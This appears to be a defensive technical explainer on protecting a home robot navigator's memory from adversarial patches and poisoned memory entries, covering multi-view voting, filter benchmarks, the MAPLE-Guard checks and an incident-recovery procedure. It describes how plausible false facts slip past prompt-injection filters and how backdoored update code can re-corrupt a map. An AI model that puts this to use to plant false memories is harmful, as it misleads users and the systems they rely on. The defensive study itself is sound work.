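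The defence worked less well in simulated driving scenes, where patches on billboards hid vehicles from a detector. It recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost to the patches.

The first version chose only the next best view, so it sometimes returned to angles it had already seen. It also needed a differentiable simulator for training. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed both restrictions. Its system learns by trial and error to plan several views ahead, and its training rewards correct predictions as well as low uncertainty. Rewarding correct predictions matters because a good attack can make a model confident in a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues report a 95% reduction in attack success across object classification, face recognition and driving.

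The navigation-safety survey by Wang and colleagues includes Embodied Active Defense among the defences for navigators, though they note that few physical defences of this kind exist. But recognising a face from four angles is very different from searching a flat. Taking three extra views of each of ten candidates, at six steps per view, would use 180 of the 500 steps allowed in the published VLFM tests. The developer would probably have to reserve these extra views for memory entries that could end a search or close off a room.

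### What three matching views can prove

Suppose the memory stores a label only when three views agree. If the detector wrongly reports a chair in 10% of views, and the errors are independent, a false chair is stored with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%.

An altered object that fools the model in 80% of views passes with probability $0.8^3$, or 51.2%, even if its errors are independent, which they probably won't be. If the same texture fools the model in all three views or in none, the object passes 80% of the time, and the second and third views add no protection. A real chair that the detector recognises in 90% of views passes only $0.9^3$, or 72.9%, of the time, so the rule also rejects more than a quarter of real chairs.

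Accepting two matches out of three recovers most of them but also helps the attacker. The last row below adds a second model that recognises 90% of real chairs and wrongly reports a chair in 10% of other cases, including cases with the altered object.

| Rule | Chance error | Altered object, independent errors | Altered object, errors coincide | Real chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view | 10% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
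| Three views out of three | 0.1% | 51.2% | 80% | 72.9% |
| Two views out of three | 2.8% | 89.6% | 80% | 97.2% |
| Two out of three, plus a second model | 0.3% | 9.0% | 8% | 87.5% |

The last rule works better against the altered object than requiring three matching views, and it also keeps more real chairs. It depends entirely on the attack not carrying over to the second model. Two detectors built on the same image encoder could easily share the error, so the second model should have a different origin. A developer can measure the overlap by showing both models the same altered objects and counting how often both fail.

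More views from the same camera are enough to catch errors caused by blur, glare, a person walking past, or a sticker that is legible from only one side. Any memory entry that an attacker would gain from controlling also needs evidence from a source other than that camera.

| Stored claim | Evidence from another source |
|---|---|
| This object is a chair | A separately trained model, or a depth image that shows the object's shape |
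| This passage is blocked | A depth or contact sensor |
| The robot is here | Wheel or inertial sensors, which ISD-SLAM compares with the laser scan |
| The study is closed, according to a sign | The building's own records, or a person responsible for it |
| The search succeeded | The user, or a model that did not choose the target |

A depth image would expose the card on the box, since the box isn't shaped like a chair. Depth is less useful for telling apart two objects of similar shape.

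### Why filters on incoming text miss false memories

Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing prompt-injection filters could protect text memories from the MPBench attacks. The table separates attacks with visible signs, such as a command to remember something, from those that look like ordinary facts or past experience.

| Filter | All attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Visible attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught |
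|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 2.7% | 74.5% | 42.3% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as its guard, did best but still missed about a third of the attacks. Retraining helped PIGuard with plausible attacks, but no filter caught even half of them. Dash and colleagues argue that the problem is structural, because these filters look for hostile instructions and a false fact contains none. A note that the study is closed for cleaning looks the same whether it is true or false, so only evidence about the room can show which it is.

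The way the agents wrote to memory made a larger difference. OpenClaw, the more conservative of the two, stored 8.3% of the false facts written to look like useful knowledge, while HERMES stored 64.5%. The agents differ in other ways too, so the writing rule may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that an easy safeguard for a navigator is to limit its memory to fixed fields for rooms, objects, positions and times, with no free text. This would keep out a false claim that the study is closed, but also a true note that the study door sticks.

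Dash and colleagues also recommend tracking sources, separating trusted from untrusted text before the agent summarises it, and checking entries after they are written. They did not test these proposals, but *MAPLE-Guard* tests several of the same ideas in groups of software agents.

### Checking an entry more than once

*MAPLE-Guard* checks a memory entry when an agent writes it, retrieves it, or copies it from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. Its risk score is a weighted sum of eight signals, with 44% of the weight on where the entry came from and how it has spread since. Based on the score and some fixed rules, the software can reject a new entry, quarantine it, label it unverified, or let it through.

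The most informative experiment compares this with a version that uses the same risk score but checks only at retrieval. The last column shows the share of outputs from non-attacking agents that retrieved poisoned memory and failed the task.

| Version | Tasks with enough correct outputs | Failed outputs that used poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Retrieval check only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
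| All four, without feedback on correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

Checking at several points helped. In another test, on questions about long conversation histories, removing the check made before sharing did more harm than removing any other check. It cut the success rate from 73.6% to 60.0% and raised the share of damaged outputs from 0.9% to 14.5%. Robots that share a map would run the equivalent check just before merging their maps.

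Most of the benefit disappeared when the system no longer learned whether its answers were correct (last row of the table). The benchmark supplied that information in the experiments, but a robot in a flat would have to get it from the user or from an independent check. The feedback is also crude. Every entry used in a task gains 0.03 in trust after a success and loses 0.05 after a failure, regardless of how much it contributed. A false record about the study could gain trust from successful trips to the kitchen if the robot retrieved it each time, and five such trips would cancel three failures.

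When there was no attack, the checks lowered success by at most 1.5 points and raised it by as much as 7.0 across ten combinations of model and benchmark. But in one of the attack tests, 56.1% of outputs were still damaged with the checks, compared with 32.3% for PIGuard alone. Combining the two defences led to more completed tasks than using either alone in both settings where the researchers tried it. On the long conversations, the combination completed 69.6% of tasks, compared with 55.4% for PIGuard and 42.3% for *MAPLE-Guard*. But 1.7% of its outputs there were damaged, compared with 0.7% for *MAPLE-Guard* alone.

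### Stop, quarantine, rebuild, retest

Suppose someone finds the card on Friday and a fixed camera shows that someone put it up on Tuesday. The robot has been collecting false chair labels for three days.

The developer first stops the robot from using its memory. The robot can often keep working from an empty map, as it would in an unfamiliar flat, which also thwarts an attacker who only wanted to halt it. Before clearing anything, the developer saves the current state as evidence and cuts the robot off from any shared map. If the map normally lasts for only one search, as in VLFM, discarding it may be the only repair needed.

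With a longer-lived memory, the developer has to quarantine more than the chair label. They use the source records to find and isolate every score, summary, success record and shared copy that depends on the suspect images. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that turn past experience into reusable skills. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Performance recovered further, but not fully, when the skills derived from them were also removed.

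The amount of true information lost when memories are deleted depends on how much each of the agent's summaries covers. In LinEra, another system in the survey, deleting a source also makes everything derived from it unreadable. When the agent summarised whole conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When each summary covered four turns, the loss was 3.8%. A navigator that writes one summary per room would probably be much easier to repair than one that writes one per day.

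For the rebuild, the developer can restore Monday's snapshot, which is quick but loses three days of true observations, or replay the log without the suspect images. Sometimes a full replay isn't necessary. If a cell holds a plain average of 0.34 over five readings, and the log shows that one of them was a false 0.9, the corrected value is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.34 - 0.9}{4} = 0.2$$

This shortcut doesn't work for a cell that keeps the maximum. The 0.9 has overwritten the second-highest reading, so the developer has to recover it from the log.

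The update code needs checking before the replay starts, because if an attacker has installed an operator like the one in *VIRUS*, clean images that contain its triggers would corrupt the map again. Lin and colleagues add that deletions and access rules made after a snapshot must still apply when it is restored, or the rebuild could bring back a room that the owner had asked the robot to forget. Rebuilding the map also does not undo the robot's past actions, such as leaving a parcel in the wrong room.

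To retest the robot, the developer first runs the same errands with the rebuilt map and with a map that never contained the card. The developer compares ordinary success as well as visits to the bathroom, because a repair that deleted half the flat from the map would also stop the false visits. If none of 30 independent errands goes to the box, the 95% interval for the true rate still reaches 11.6%, so a few trips without a false visit are weak evidence that the repair worked. The robot should also run for a while with its memory switched on, because the fault returned in some repaired systems in the survey after later updates.

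Finally, the developer puts the card back on the box. If the robot stores the false chair again, the cleanup removed the earlier false label from the map but did not fix the weakness that let it in.
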